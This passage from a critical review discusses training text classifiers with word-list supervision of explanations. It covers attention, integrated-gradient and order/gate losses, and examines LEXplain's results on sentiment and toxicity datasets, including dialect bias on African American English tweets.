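An explanation can show which words a classifier relies on, but it doesn't change the classifier. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, criticize explanation methods in general for this. Their example is a toxicity classifier that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. The explanation correctly attributed the high score to the word "gay", but the classifier still had to be fixed. Liu and Avci therefore made the explanation part of the training loss, so that a developer who knows which words should or shouldn't matter can train the classifier accordingly.

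Classifiers pick up accidental cues such as this one, or African American English in toxicity data, because the cues often predict the right label in the training data. Film reviews provide less harmful examples. In *A Lexicon-Based Supervised Attention Model for Neural Sentiment Analysis*, Zou, Gui and colleagues (2018) show an attention model that gave high weights to the name "Leonardo Dicaprio", which usually appears in positive reviews, leaving less weight for the word "charismatic".

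Human rationales could steer a model away from such cues, but they take people a long time to produce. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) timed crowd workers on 200 film-review sentences from SST. The workers were given the correct label and still took 110 seconds per sentence to mark the words supporting it. At that rate, marking the 6,920 training sentences in the two-label version of SST would take about 212 hours.

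A lexicon avoids this work because a program can mark the listed words automatically. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call these marks "distantly-labeled" rationales in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*. They accept that the marks are worse than an expert's, but argue that they are reliable enough to be useful.

### Promoting words and suppressing words

Lexicon supervision adds a second term to the training loss:

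L = L_task + λ L_expl

Here L_task is the classification loss, and L_expl, weighted by λ, measures how far the relevance scores are from the targets set by the word list. Training must be able to adjust the scores in small steps, so these methods use attention weights, gradients, or deletion scores in a differentiable form.

A *promoting* loss raises the scores of listed words, such as insults or words of praise. A *suppressing* loss lowers them, usually for identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Promotion treats a listed word as evidence wherever it occurs, which is a mistake for "classic" in the review of the Disney sequel. Suppression assumes only that a listed word is not evidence by itself, and leaves the classifier to find evidence elsewhere. It fails when the listed word is the evidence, for instance when someone uses an identity term as an insult.

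### Sentiment strength as a target for attention

Zou and colleagues use attention to give sentiment words more weight. Their classifier is a recurrent network, an older design than BERT, that processes a review word by word in both directions. One set of attention weights combines the word vectors in each sentence into a sentence vector, and a second set combines the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole review.

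Their lexicon gives each word a score between −1 (very negative) and 1 (very positive). They drop the sign to get a strength d, set d to 0 for unlisted words, and turn the strengths into target attention weights:

a*_t = exp(λ_w d_t) / Σ_j exp(λ_w d_j)

The scale λ_w, set to 3, controls how concentrated the targets are on strong words. Suppose the strengths for "a great film" are 0, 0.8 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 11.02 and 1, so the targets are about 0.08, 0.85 and 0.08. With a scale of 1, the target for "great" would be only 0.53. The targets also depend on sentence length. With a scale of 3, "great" would get 0.37 in a 20-word sentence whose other words all had a strength of 0.

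The loss is the cross-entropy between the targets and the network's own weights a_t:

L_expl = −Σ_t a*_t log a_t

If the network spreads its attention evenly over "a great film", this loss is 1.10. It reaches its minimum, 0.54, when the attention weights match the targets.

With the sign dropped, the lexicon marks which words the network should focus on, and the network can learn from context whether each one is positive or negative. The word "long", for example, has a strength of 0.42 and counts as negative in two of the lists that Zou and colleagues merged. That label fits the "long wait" in a one-star restaurant review but not the "immediate and long lasting" appeal praised in a ten-star film review.

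The table gives accuracies for three ways of combining the word vectors in the same network:

| Dataset | Plain average | Unsupervised attention | Attention with lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (10 grades) | 0.484 | 0.492 | 0.494 |
| Yelp 2013 (5 grades) | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| Yelp 2014 (5 grades) | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.651 |

The lexicon improves accuracy only slightly. On IMDB, the network classifies about 18 more of the 9,112 test reviews correctly with it, and Zou and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. The lexicon helped more in a network that processes text in only one direction, raising accuracy on Yelp 2014 from 0.631 to 0.647. That would make sense if the lexicon mostly supplies what a better network learns anyway. The evidence that the explanations improved is the "Dicaprio" sentence, in which the supervised network put its weight on "charismatic".

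### Preset targets for insults and identity terms

Liu and Avci supervise a different kind of relevance score, *integrated gradients*. The calculation starts from an uninformative baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the vectors x of the actual text. At each step, it records how sensitive the output f is to each input number:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

A word's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its vector. The scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output between the baseline and the text. Liu and Avci approximate the integral with 50 steps, which lengthened training from 1 minute to 30 minutes. With 10 steps, training took 6 minutes.

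The added loss is the squared distance between the scores and preset targets t_i:

L_expl = Σ_i (a_i − t_i)²

Identity terms have a target of 0. An unlisted word's target is its current score, so it adds nothing to the loss. For suppression, Liu and Avci chose a λ of one million, which makes the constraint nearly absolute. A score of 0.01 on an identity term adds 100 to the loss, while giving the correct label a probability of 0.10 adds 2.30.

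Researchers trained a small convolutional network, which looks at runs of two to four words, on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. When they suppressed the influence of identity terms, the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell to 0.141, and "I am straight" scored 0.144. F1 for toxic comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752 on the ordinary test set. Replacing every identity term with one shared token also treated all groups alike, but it lowered F1 to 0.607.

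To promote known toxic words, Liu and Avci gave them a target of 1 and trained on small fractions of the data. With 5 per cent of the comments, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Accuracy improved by a wide margin with 1 and 5 per cent of the data, but the advantage shrank as the ordinary classifier had enough examples to learn the toxic words itself. With very little data, however, a rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier, so someone with a good list and few labelled examples might as well use the list directly.

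A target of 1 is also crude. The output is a probability, so the scores in a comment can add up to at most 1. Two insults can therefore both reach their targets only if other words have negative scores.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, apply suppression to BERT. Their list has 25 group identifiers, which they picked from the most heavily weighted words in a simple linear classifier of hate speech. The loss is

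L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

where the sum covers the listed words in the text. The score φ(w) is the average change in the output when the program masks the word w, taken over many versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. It therefore estimates what the word contributes whatever its neighbours are. Pushing this to zero still allows the classifier to react to a group identifier in combination with, say, a dehumanising verb. Integrated gradients have no such allowance, because they score the word as it stands in its sentence.

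Kennedy and colleagues trained on posts from the social network Gab and also tested on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the listed groups. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so every article the classifier flagged counted as a false positive.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Deleting the 25 words | 63.4 | 10.2% |
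| Suppression, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Suppression, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

Deletion and the stronger suppression flagged about equally few articles, but F1 was three points higher with suppression. Most of the difference is in recall, which was 69 per cent with suppression and 60 per cent with deletion, because a classifier misses some of the hate when deletion hides which group a post is about. This is probably the best argument for supervising explanations instead of just editing the text.

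Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, only partly reproduced the result. They reran the Gab experiment with α = 0.1 and got lower scores throughout, but suppression again raised both F1 (from 60.1 to 64.2) and accuracy on the news articles (from 70.5 to 74.6). With training data from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, the stronger suppression raised accuracy on the articles from 92.3 to 95.4 in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment but lowered it from 91.9 to 90.9 in the rerun.

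### Words the list misses and words that don't matter

Huang and colleagues examine the faults of word-list marks and try to design losses that tolerate them. In one of their examples, a review sentence calls a film "painful to watch" but promises that viewers who take a chance "will be rewarded" with "accomplished and riveting" acting. Matching against a lexicon marks "painful" and "riveting". An expert also marked "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished", and gave "painful" an importance of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for "riveting". So the list misses words that matter in this sentence (*insufficiency*) and treats the words it marks as equally important (*indiscrimination*).

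The usual loss makes both faults worse. Huang and colleagues measure a word's salience s_i as its share of the total gradient in the text, so the saliences add up to 1. If the text contains k listed words, the standard loss, which they call the base loss, gives each of them an equal share:

L_base = Σ_listed (s_i − 1/k)²

When two words are listed, each has a target of 0.5. This leaves a target of zero for "but" and "rewarded" and pulls "painful" and "riveting" towards the same value.

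The *order loss* addresses insufficiency. It requires only that every listed word outrank every unlisted one:

L_order = Σ_listed [min(s_i / m − 1, 0)]²

Here m is the highest salience of any unlisted word. Suppose "riveting" has a salience of 0.30, "but" 0.20 and "painful" 0.10, and all other words have lower values. "Riveting" adds nothing to the loss because it outranks "but". "Painful" adds (0.10/0.20 − 1)² = 0.25, and would add nothing once its salience passed 0.20. Unlisted words can therefore keep a good deal of salience. However, the loss still pushes "painful" above "but", which is the wrong order for this sentence.

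The *gate loss* is the answer to indiscrimination. Before applying the base loss to a text, the program makes a random draw:

L_gate = Bern(1 − Σ_listed s_i) × L_base

Bern(p) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The program applies the loss with probability 0.6 when the listed words together hold 0.4 of the salience, and with probability 0.1 when they hold 0.9. The idea is that the useful listed words gain salience early in training, and the gate then mostly closes before the loss can raise the useless ones to the same level. The gate also works with the order loss.

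Huang and colleagues tested these losses with a convolutional network on SST and on ACE-2005, a dataset for detecting words that report an event, such as an attack or an arrest. The figures are averages of five runs:

| Training loss | SST accuracy | ACE-2005 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No lexicon | 0.847 | 0.698 |
| Base | 0.851 | 0.705 |
| Gate | 0.852 | 0.714 |
| Order | 0.862 | 0.715 |
| Gate and order | 0.861 | 0.726 |

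The base loss and their version of Liu and Avci's penalty barely helped; the penalty reached 0.848 and 0.703. Most of the benefit thus depended on allowing for the list's mistakes. The order loss also held up well when they removed 30 per cent of the list's marks at random, while the base loss lost nearly all its advantage. When they marked random words as list words, the base loss performed worse than the network without a lexicon before the false marks reached 10 per cent. The gate loss performed 0.6 per cent worse with up to 15 per cent false marks.

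Coverage explains some of the difference between the two datasets. Only 56.7 per cent of SST training sentences contain a listed word, so the rest get no guidance. Most of the sentences with a listed word have only one, so the gate can't choose between listed words. In ACE-2005, 88.7 per cent of sentences contain a listed word, and the average is 4.66 listed words per sentence. A longer list covers more texts but also marks more words that don't matter. Zou and colleagues' much larger lexicon, with 156,242 entries, covers 96.8 per cent of the words in their reviews, but that figure includes neutral words.

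Both of Huang and colleagues' lists came from annotations already in the datasets. The SST list consists of words that people had rated as extreme when the dataset was built, and the ACE-2005 list consists of words labelled as event triggers in the training set.

### Lists compared with marked texts

Joshi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a lexicon and human rationales. They trained the same encoder on SST with no guidance, with rationales that people had marked sentence by sentence, or with marks from two general sentiment lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet. Then they tested it on other kinds of review without further training. The accuracies below are for the combination of gradient scores and absolute-error loss, averaged over three runs:

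| Guidance | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| Marked texts | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |
| Lexicon | 94.53 | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 |

Guidance made almost no difference on SST, which may be why earlier work found little benefit. It helped on unfamiliar reviews, where the lexicon did as well as the marked texts and took far less effort to produce. Joshi and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from marks on SST sentences is specific to SST, whereas a general lexicon contains words that carry sentiment in any review. The unguided model's accuracy on long film reviews varied by almost seven points between runs, so the six-point gain there is less certain than it looks.

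The lexicon also did slightly better than marked texts on pairs of film reviews, each made up of an original and a version edited to reverse its meaning. With the same scores and loss, the model got both reviews in a pair right 83.5 per cent of the time with the lexicon, 81.5 with marked texts and 73.9 with no guidance. The lexicon did worse on short artificial sentences that test single skills, such as coping with typos or unfamiliar names. Only one lexicon-guided model had a lower average failure rate on these sentences than the unguided model. Joshi and colleagues suspect that a general list can hinder the model when a case needs more specific knowledge.

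The evidence for the order loss is also weaker. With marked texts and gradient scores, it reached 84.5 per cent on long film reviews, below the unguided model, although with attention scores it reached 95.5. A model can satisfy the order loss by ranking the marked words barely above the rest, which may be too little guidance. But text-by-text marks have fewer of the faults that the order loss is meant to tolerate, so these results don't settle whether it suits lexicons.

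### How much depends on the list

Identity terms seem to transfer less well between datasets than sentiment words, which transfer fairly well between kinds of review. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) applied Kennedy and colleagues' suppression method and word list to tweets about women. They measured how well the classifier separated hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same identity term, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Suppression raised the score from 71.0 to 78.1, but with only "woman" and "women" removed from the list, the score was 68.6, lower than with no list. On real tweets, F1 for the hateful class was 70.2 without suppression, 60.5 with the full list and 43.7 with the shortened one.

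The two missing words mattered most for this dataset, so the test is severe. It is also realistic, because a developer can't list a group that nobody thought of. A machine translation of the list into Italian did no better, with F1 on real tweets slightly below that of ordinary BERT. Attanasio and colleagues' method uses no list and instead penalises the encoder whenever a token draws on too few of its neighbours. It scored 80.1 on the separation test and 70.8 on the English tweets.

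Lists also go out of date. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes a lexicon of 974 Chinese internet expressions that look harmless but convey abuse. Its compilers searched crowd-edited guides to online slang, earlier research, and comments on contentious topics on the social network Weibo. A conventional list of insults would miss such terms, and guiding a classifier toward the listed words could draw its attention away from the unlisted ones.

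### Lists and priors from language models

A language model could write the list, or replace it with advice about each text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) takes the first approach, although it uses the list to remove toxicity from generated text, not to supervise a classifier. A language model continues 8,000 prompts, picks out the toxic signals in its own output, and keeps the most frequent ones as its list. Even closely related models produce different lists, so the lexicon depends on which model writes it.

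Word lists drawn from language models may have gaps. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences as training data for systems that clean up toxic text. Those systems did up to 30 per cent worse than systems trained on human examples, which Pletenev and colleagues attribute to the models' small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. A lexicon drawn from the same models would probably share that weakness.

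*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes the second approach. For each training text, the method hides random sets of words, uses Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to estimate how probable the correct label is without them, and fits a score for every word, much as LIME does. It then trains RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, to match its integrated gradients to these scores. Each score applies to a word in a particular text, which avoids the main fault of a lexicon, and no one has to mark words by hand.

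The same paper describes a problem that also affects ordinary word lists when a task has many similar labels. In requests to a voice assistant, "alarm" is an equally strong sign of the labels "set alarm" and "query alarm". Promoting it could make the classifier confuse the two more often, whereas "check" would help tell them apart. The researchers therefore include all the labels in the prompt, so that the language model can use the alternatives as context.

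On Banking77, a dataset of customer questions with 77 labels, they combined these scores with LIME scores from the same language model and integrated gradients from an earlier RoBERTa model. Accuracy rose from 92.63 to 93.51 per cent. It rose much more, from 70.29 to 84.97 per cent, on questions that GPT-4o had altered by adding or swapping in keywords from other labels. Comprehensiveness, measured here as a percentage of the original probability, rose from 56.73 to 68.21, and sufficiency improved from 35.87 to 23.98.

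About half of the gain on the altered questions didn't require the language model. Training RoBERTa to match the integrated gradients of an earlier version of itself, trained only on the same data, raised accuracy to 77.91. The researchers also used their own word scores to choose which labels' keywords to insert, so the test may favour a classifier trained on those scores.

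## LEXplain: word-list supervision added to a self-explaining classifier

LEXplain uses a word list to supervise the phrase scores that SelfExplain produces while it classifies. Ahia and colleagues built it because many of SelfExplain's top phrases, such as the planet fragment, didn't seem to fit the predicted label. SelfExplain learns its phrase scores only as a by-product of learning to predict labels, so nothing in its training favours sensible phrases over odd ones. LEXplain adds a loss that favours phrases containing a listed word.

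### The added loss

LEXplain keeps SelfExplain's main classifier and its local layer, but drops the global layer because early experiments showed no difference without it. As before, the relevance score of phrase j is the main classifier's probability for a label c, minus the local layer's probability for c without that phrase:

r_j = l(c) − s_j(c)

Rajagopal and colleagues define c as the predicted label, while Ahia and colleagues define it as the correct one. When a two-label classifier is wrong, the two definitions rank the phrases in opposite orders, because whatever raises one label's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. Nobody knows the correct label of a new text, so a working system would have to use the predicted label.

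The new loss assumes that a listed word is a good reason for the label, and that the model should therefore be "confused" without it. A completely confused classifier gives every label the same probability. This is the uniform distribution u, which is 0.50 and 0.50 for two labels. For every phrase that contains a listed word, the loss measures how far s_j is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

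D_KL(s_j, u) = Σ_k s_j(k) ln( s_j(k) / u(k) )

The sum runs over the labels k. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. With two labels and a uniform u, it can't exceed 0.69.

Suppose the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.95 for "toxic", and the local layer gives 0.90 for "toxic" without the phrase "the biggest idiot". The relevance score is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The divergence is

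0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.50) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Training lowers this loss by moving s_j towards 0.50. If s_j reaches 0.50, the divergence is zero and the relevance score is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The phrase was nearly irrelevant before and now accounts for almost half of the probability, although the prediction for the full text is still 0.95.

The uniform target also limits the relevance score of a listed phrase. If s_j starts at 0.10, the relevance score is 0.85, but the loss is again 0.37 because 0.10 is as far from uniform as 0.90. Training then raises s_j to 0.50, which lowers the relevance score to 0.45. In the earlier example "the plot falls flat", adding "flat" to the list would lower its score from 0.78 to 0.40. Unlisted phrases are not limited this way, so one of them could still rank first.

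In practice, another part of the training probably prevents this in most cases. The full loss is

L = L_task + α₁ L_local + α₂ L_lexicon

where L_task is the classification loss, L_lexicon is the new term, and L_local comes from SelfExplain. L_local requires a weighted sum of all the s_j to predict the correct label. Once the listed phrases are at 0.50, the easiest way to achieve this is for the unlisted phrases to favour the correct label strongly. Take one listed phrase at 0.50 and one unlisted phrase at 0.98, with equal weights. Their average is 0.74, which predicts the correct label, and the unlisted phrase's relevance score is 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.03. The two terms together therefore tend to raise listed phrases and lower the others. Ahia and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for α₁, and 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 for α₂, so the lexicon term always had at least eight times the weight of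 the local term.

The formula treats positive and negative listed words the same way. The target is uniform in both cases, so a word of praise in a hostile review becomes a reason for the negative label. In the review of the Disney sequel, for example, LEXplain explains its negative label with "the classic disney adaptation", the phrase SelfExplain also gives, rather than with "lackluster" or "unessential".

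Other published examples show the intended effect. For the "biggest idiot" sentence, LEXplain's top phrase is "the biggest idiot". For a favourable review of the film *Big Bad Love*, SelfExplain's top phrase is the title and LEXplain's is "a solid performance". In one tweet, the writer says "I'm so ugly", reveals that this is an April Fools' joke, and then insults whoever believed it. SelfExplain's phrase is "you thought" and LEXplain's is "so ugly". LEXplain's phrase is at least harsh, but it describes the writer, and neither explanation includes the insult aimed at the reader.

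### Data and word lists

The experiments use the SST-2 film-review sentences and two sets of tweets, DWMW17 and FDCL18, named after their creators' initials and the year of publication. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built DWMW17 for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They drew a random sample of about 25,000 matching tweets, and at least three crowd workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

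Every tweet in DWMW17, hostile or not, contains a Hatebase term, which matters for a method based on word lists. Some of those terms are ordinary words such as "bird" and "charlie". Ahia and colleagues merge hate speech and offensive language into one toxic label, which covers about 83 per cent of the tweets. FDCL18 has about 100,000 tweets, sampled differently. After Ahia and colleagues remove spam and merge the hateful and abusive tweets, just over a third of the remaining tweets are toxic.

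The sentiment list has 2,470 words from two existing lexicons. The toxicity list has 350 words from an existing lexicon of abusive words, all of which appear in the tweets. Ahia and colleagues also tried to make a list of non-toxic words from the most salient words in harmless tweets, but it didn't improve the explanations, so they applied the lexicon loss only to toxic training tweets. A harmless training tweet that contains a listed word doesn't contribute to this loss, so this supervision includes no examples of insults used harmlessly.

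Both models use the XLNet encoder and train for five epochs (passes through the training data), with the same settings apart from the new loss and its weights. Ahia and colleagues chose those weights on development data held out from training. They report one figure per model, without the spread over repeated runs.

### The rank of listed words

The simplest check is whether phrases containing listed words move up the ranking. Ahia and colleagues measure this with the mean reciprocal rank. A phrase scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores.

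In another version of the experiment, LEXplain was trained with a random half of the word list, and the test counted only words from the other half. This shows whether LEXplain has learned something about toxic or emotional words in general.

| Dataset | Full list: SelfExplain | Full list: LEXplain | Held-out half: SelfExplain | Held-out half: LEXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
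| DWMW17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| SST-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Listed words ranked slightly higher in every case. A phrase that always came fourth would score 0.25, and one that always came third would score 0.33. The increase in listed words was especially noticeable in first place, which is what a user would see, and the average doesn't fully reflect this. Even so, the changes are modest for such a heavily weighted loss, given that this test measures almost exactly what the loss trains.

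The gains for the held-out words are 0.04 on all three datasets, at least as large as the gains with the full list. This is probably because the encoder gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a change to the score of "idiot" also changes the score of "moron". But insults often occur together, so a phrase with a held-out word may also contain a word from the training half, and the loss would then have raised that phrase's score directly. Ahia and colleagues don't separate these two effects, and they tried only one random split.

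### How well the top phrases predict the label

Ahia and colleagues ran the retrained-classifier test on each text's top phrase and on its top two. The figures show how often the new classifier reproduced the original model's prediction, in per cent:

| Dataset | Top phrase: SelfExplain | Top phrase: LEXplain | Top two: SelfExplain | Top two: LEXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.99 | 68.00 | 68.90 | 70.00 |
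| FDCL18 | 82.25 | 83.79 | 87.37 | 87.79 |
| DWMW17 | 88.16 | 85.12 | 89.00 | 91.10 |

LEXplain did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the top phrase on DWMW17, where accuracy fell by three points, or about 106 of the 3,501 test tweets. Averaged over the three datasets, LEXplain's advantage with a single phrase was only half a point.

On DWMW17, a classifier that ignored the phrase and always answered "toxic" would score about 83 per cent for SelfExplain and 81 for LEXplain, because that is roughly how often each model predicts "toxic". SelfExplain's top phrase adds about five points to that baseline, and LEXplain's adds about four. The way the tweets were collected may explain LEXplain's lower score. If harmless tweets also contain abusive words, and LEXplain ranks those words first, the new classifier can't identify the tweet as harmless from the phrase alone. A second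 phrase apparently provides the missing context, as LEXplain leads by two points when the new classifier is given both.

The SST-2 figures are surprisingly low for both models. Rajagopal and colleagues reported 84 per cent for SelfExplain's local phrases on this task, using at most two phrases, but here the same method scores 68.90 per cent with two phrases. Predicting the model's labels instead of the correct ones can't explain the 15-point gap, because the two sets of labels differ for only about 7 per cent of sentences. Changes in the set-up seem to affect this test much more than the lexicon does.

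Ahia and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from it as from the full input, but the original model never receives the explanation in this test.

### Which explanations people preferred

The human comparison produced the clearest result. For each dataset, three computer science graduate students looked at 50 test texts, each with its correct label, the predicted label and the two explanations in random order. They chose the better explanation of the predicted label, or answered that both were satisfactory or neither was. Ahia and colleagues took the majority answer for each text:

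| Answer | DWMW17 | FDCL18 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXplain preferred | 24% | 34% | 28% |
| SelfExplain preferred | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Both satisfactory | 24% | 42% | 36% |
| Neither satisfactory | 46% | 16% | 26% |

In total, annotators preferred LEXplain's explanations on 43 texts and SelfExplain's on 12, a split that would be very unlikely if they had no preference. This is good evidence that the word list makes explanations more plausible.

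But in every dataset the annotators had no preference between the two explanations for most texts, and on DWMW17 their most common answer was that neither was satisfactory. If every preferred explanation counts as satisfactory, LEXplain satisfied the annotators on 48 per cent of the DWMW17 tweets, 76 per cent of the FDCL18 tweets and 64 per cent of the film reviews, compared with 30, 50 and 46 per cent for SelfExplain. The instructions also included a separate answer for identical explanations, but the published results don't show it. Identical pairs, such as those for the Disney review, presumably count as "both satisfactory", though a reader might well find neither phrase convincing.

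The method also nearly guarantees this result. Someone choosing the better reason for the label "toxic" will probably pick the phrase with an insult in it, and the lexicon is a list of insults. A useful comparison would have been a program that ignores the classifier and shows any phrase containing a listed word. If annotators liked its phrases as much as LEXplain's, their preference would come from the list alone.

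### Accuracy

LEXplain classified the texts about as accurately as SelfExplain:

| Dataset | SelfExplain | LEXplain |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.35 | 93.92 |
| FDCL18 | 93.94 | 94.10 |
| DWMW17 | 96.06 | 96.30 |

The SST-2 difference is very small, probably five sentences. The two percentages match 814 and 819 correct answers out of the 872 development sentences, and 93.92 per cent doesn't match any whole number of the 1,821 test sentences. The figures therefore probably come from the development set, which Ahia and colleagues also used to choose the loss weights. Rajagopal and colleagues had reported 94.3 per cent on that set for XLNet with only the local layer, which is higher than either result here. The results support the claim that the lexicon loss doesn't reduce accuracy, but they aren't evidence of a gain.

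### False alarms on African American English

Ahia and colleagues hoped that guiding a classifier towards abusive words would also make it rely less on dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) had shown how serious that problem was by training classifiers on the same two sets of tweets, DWMW17 and FDCL18. The DWMW17 classifier labelled 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive, but only 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The FDCL18 classifier wrongly labelled 26.0 per cent of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of tweets in white-aligned English.

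The table shows how often SelfExplain and LEXplain flagged harmless tweets (false positives) and missed toxic ones (false negatives), in per cent:

| Tweets | False positives: SelfExplain | False positives: LEXplain | False negatives: SelfExplain | False negatives: LEXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17, all | 10.98 | 5.99 | 2.48 | 3.24 |
| DWMW17, AAE | 21.69 | 12.05 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| FDCL18, all | 3.94 | 4.24 | 10.05 | 9.03 |
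| FDCL18, AAE | 12.43 | 13.87 | 4.21 | 3.36 |

The paper predicts that a classifier relying on dialect will label harmless tweets as toxic more often. These errors are false positives, as the paper's table correctly labels them, but the text calls them "false negatives".

On DWMW17, false positives on AAE tweets fell from 21.69 to 12.05 per cent, and Ahia and colleagues cite this as evidence that LEXplain reduces reliance on dialect. On FDCL18, they rose from 12.43 to 13.87 per cent. The paper reports the rise, but its abstract and conclusion mention only the improvement in fairness.

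Both changes involve very few tweets. The DWMW17 percentages match a drop from 18 to 10 false alarms among 83 harmless AAE tweets, and the FDCL18 percentages match a rise from 43 to 48 among 346. The accuracies imply that DWMW17 also has about 1,820 toxic AAE tweets, and that the number missed rose from 20 to 29 with LEXplain, so the drop in false alarms came with a similar rise in misses.

That trade-off suggests a simpler explanation than reduced reliance on dialect. On DWMW17, LEXplain labels fewer tweets toxic overall, so it produces fewer false positives and misses more abuse. The false positive rate fell by almost the same proportion for all tweets as for AAE tweets, and the AAE rate was about twice the overall rate with either model. On FDCL18, LEXplain labels slightly more tweets toxic, and the AAE false positive rate was a little over three times the overall rate with either model.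 A smaller absolute gap on DWMW17 would still benefit AAE speakers, but a developer might have achieved much the same result by raising the probability threshold for labeling a tweet toxic.

Two earlier papers, each sharing an author with LEXplain, had warned against using DWMW17 to measure this kind of bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained an encoder so that a second network could not recover the dialect from its vectors. This lowered the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged as abusive from 20.94 to 17.69 per cent on FDCL18, but raised it from 38.27 to 42.59 per cent on DWMW17, the opposite of LEXplain's pattern. Annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the AAE tweets in the DWMW17 test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. Xia and colleagues concluded that the DWMW17 result wasn't representative. The same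 objection applies to Ahia and colleagues, who have 83 such tweets.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that debiasing methods behaved erratically on DWMW17. They attributed this to how the tweets were collected and moved those results to an appendix. Their main experiments used FDCL18, the dataset on which LEXplain did slightly worse than its baseline.

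Zhou and colleagues also offer a possible reason for the rise on FDCL18. In their tests, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier flagged 65 per cent of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word. The classifier already relied too heavily on such words, and LEXplain's loss promotes abusive words further. Many of the words that offend outsiders are also part of everyday AAE. Sap and colleagues found that "ass", for example, was strongly associated with the toxic labels, although "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". A breakdown of LEXplain's errors on harmless tweets with listed words would show whether this caused the rise, but Ahia and colleagues don't provide one. The difference is only five tweets, so it may be due to chance.

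A more basic problem is that the labels themselves are biased. Sap and colleagues asked new crowd workers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, and scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the dialect. Some of the AAE tweets labeled toxic in these datasets are therefore probably harmless, but flagging them counts as correct. The true rate of false alarms is likely to be higher than the table shows, for both models.

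A word list doesn't correct such labels. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct them directly. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English, and changed the label if a classifier found the rewrite harmless. This relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in the training data and reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 16.84 to 12.69 per cent, more than any change to the training method did. They caution against using the procedure in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE.

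Ahia and colleagues acknowledge that their dialect labels are an imperfect proxy for race, because a statistical model inferred them from the words in each tweet. They also say that the annotators had too little social context, and that bias in a lexicon can pass into the classifier and its explanations.

### Plausibility without a guarantee of faithfulness

The main claim in the paper's abstract is that LEXplain "consistently improves the plausibility" of explanations. The version on the publisher's website omits the word "plausibility", so Ahia and colleagues appear to claim a general improvement there. The human comparison supports only the claim about plausibility.

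The LEXplain paper concedes that there is "no theoretical guarantee" that the explanations reflect how the model makes its predictions, a limitation it says most interpretability methods share. It says that starting from SelfExplain reduces the problem, because SelfExplain's training makes the local layer agree with the main classifier. But, as with SelfExplain itself, that agreement gives little evidence about which phrase should rank first. The paper also acknowledges that LEXplain needs a reliable word list for each new task and was tested with only one encoder.

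The paper doesn't test how deleting the top phrase from a text affects the original classifier. It doesn't include even a small deletion test like SelfExplain's. Such a test would have taken little compute, and it would have checked whether the relevance scores mean what they appear to mean. If "the biggest idiot" has a score of 0.45 and the full sentence has a 0.95 probability of being "toxic", then deleting those words should lower the probability to about 0.50. Running the classifier on "she is on the planet" would test this.

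## The case for doubting built-in explanations

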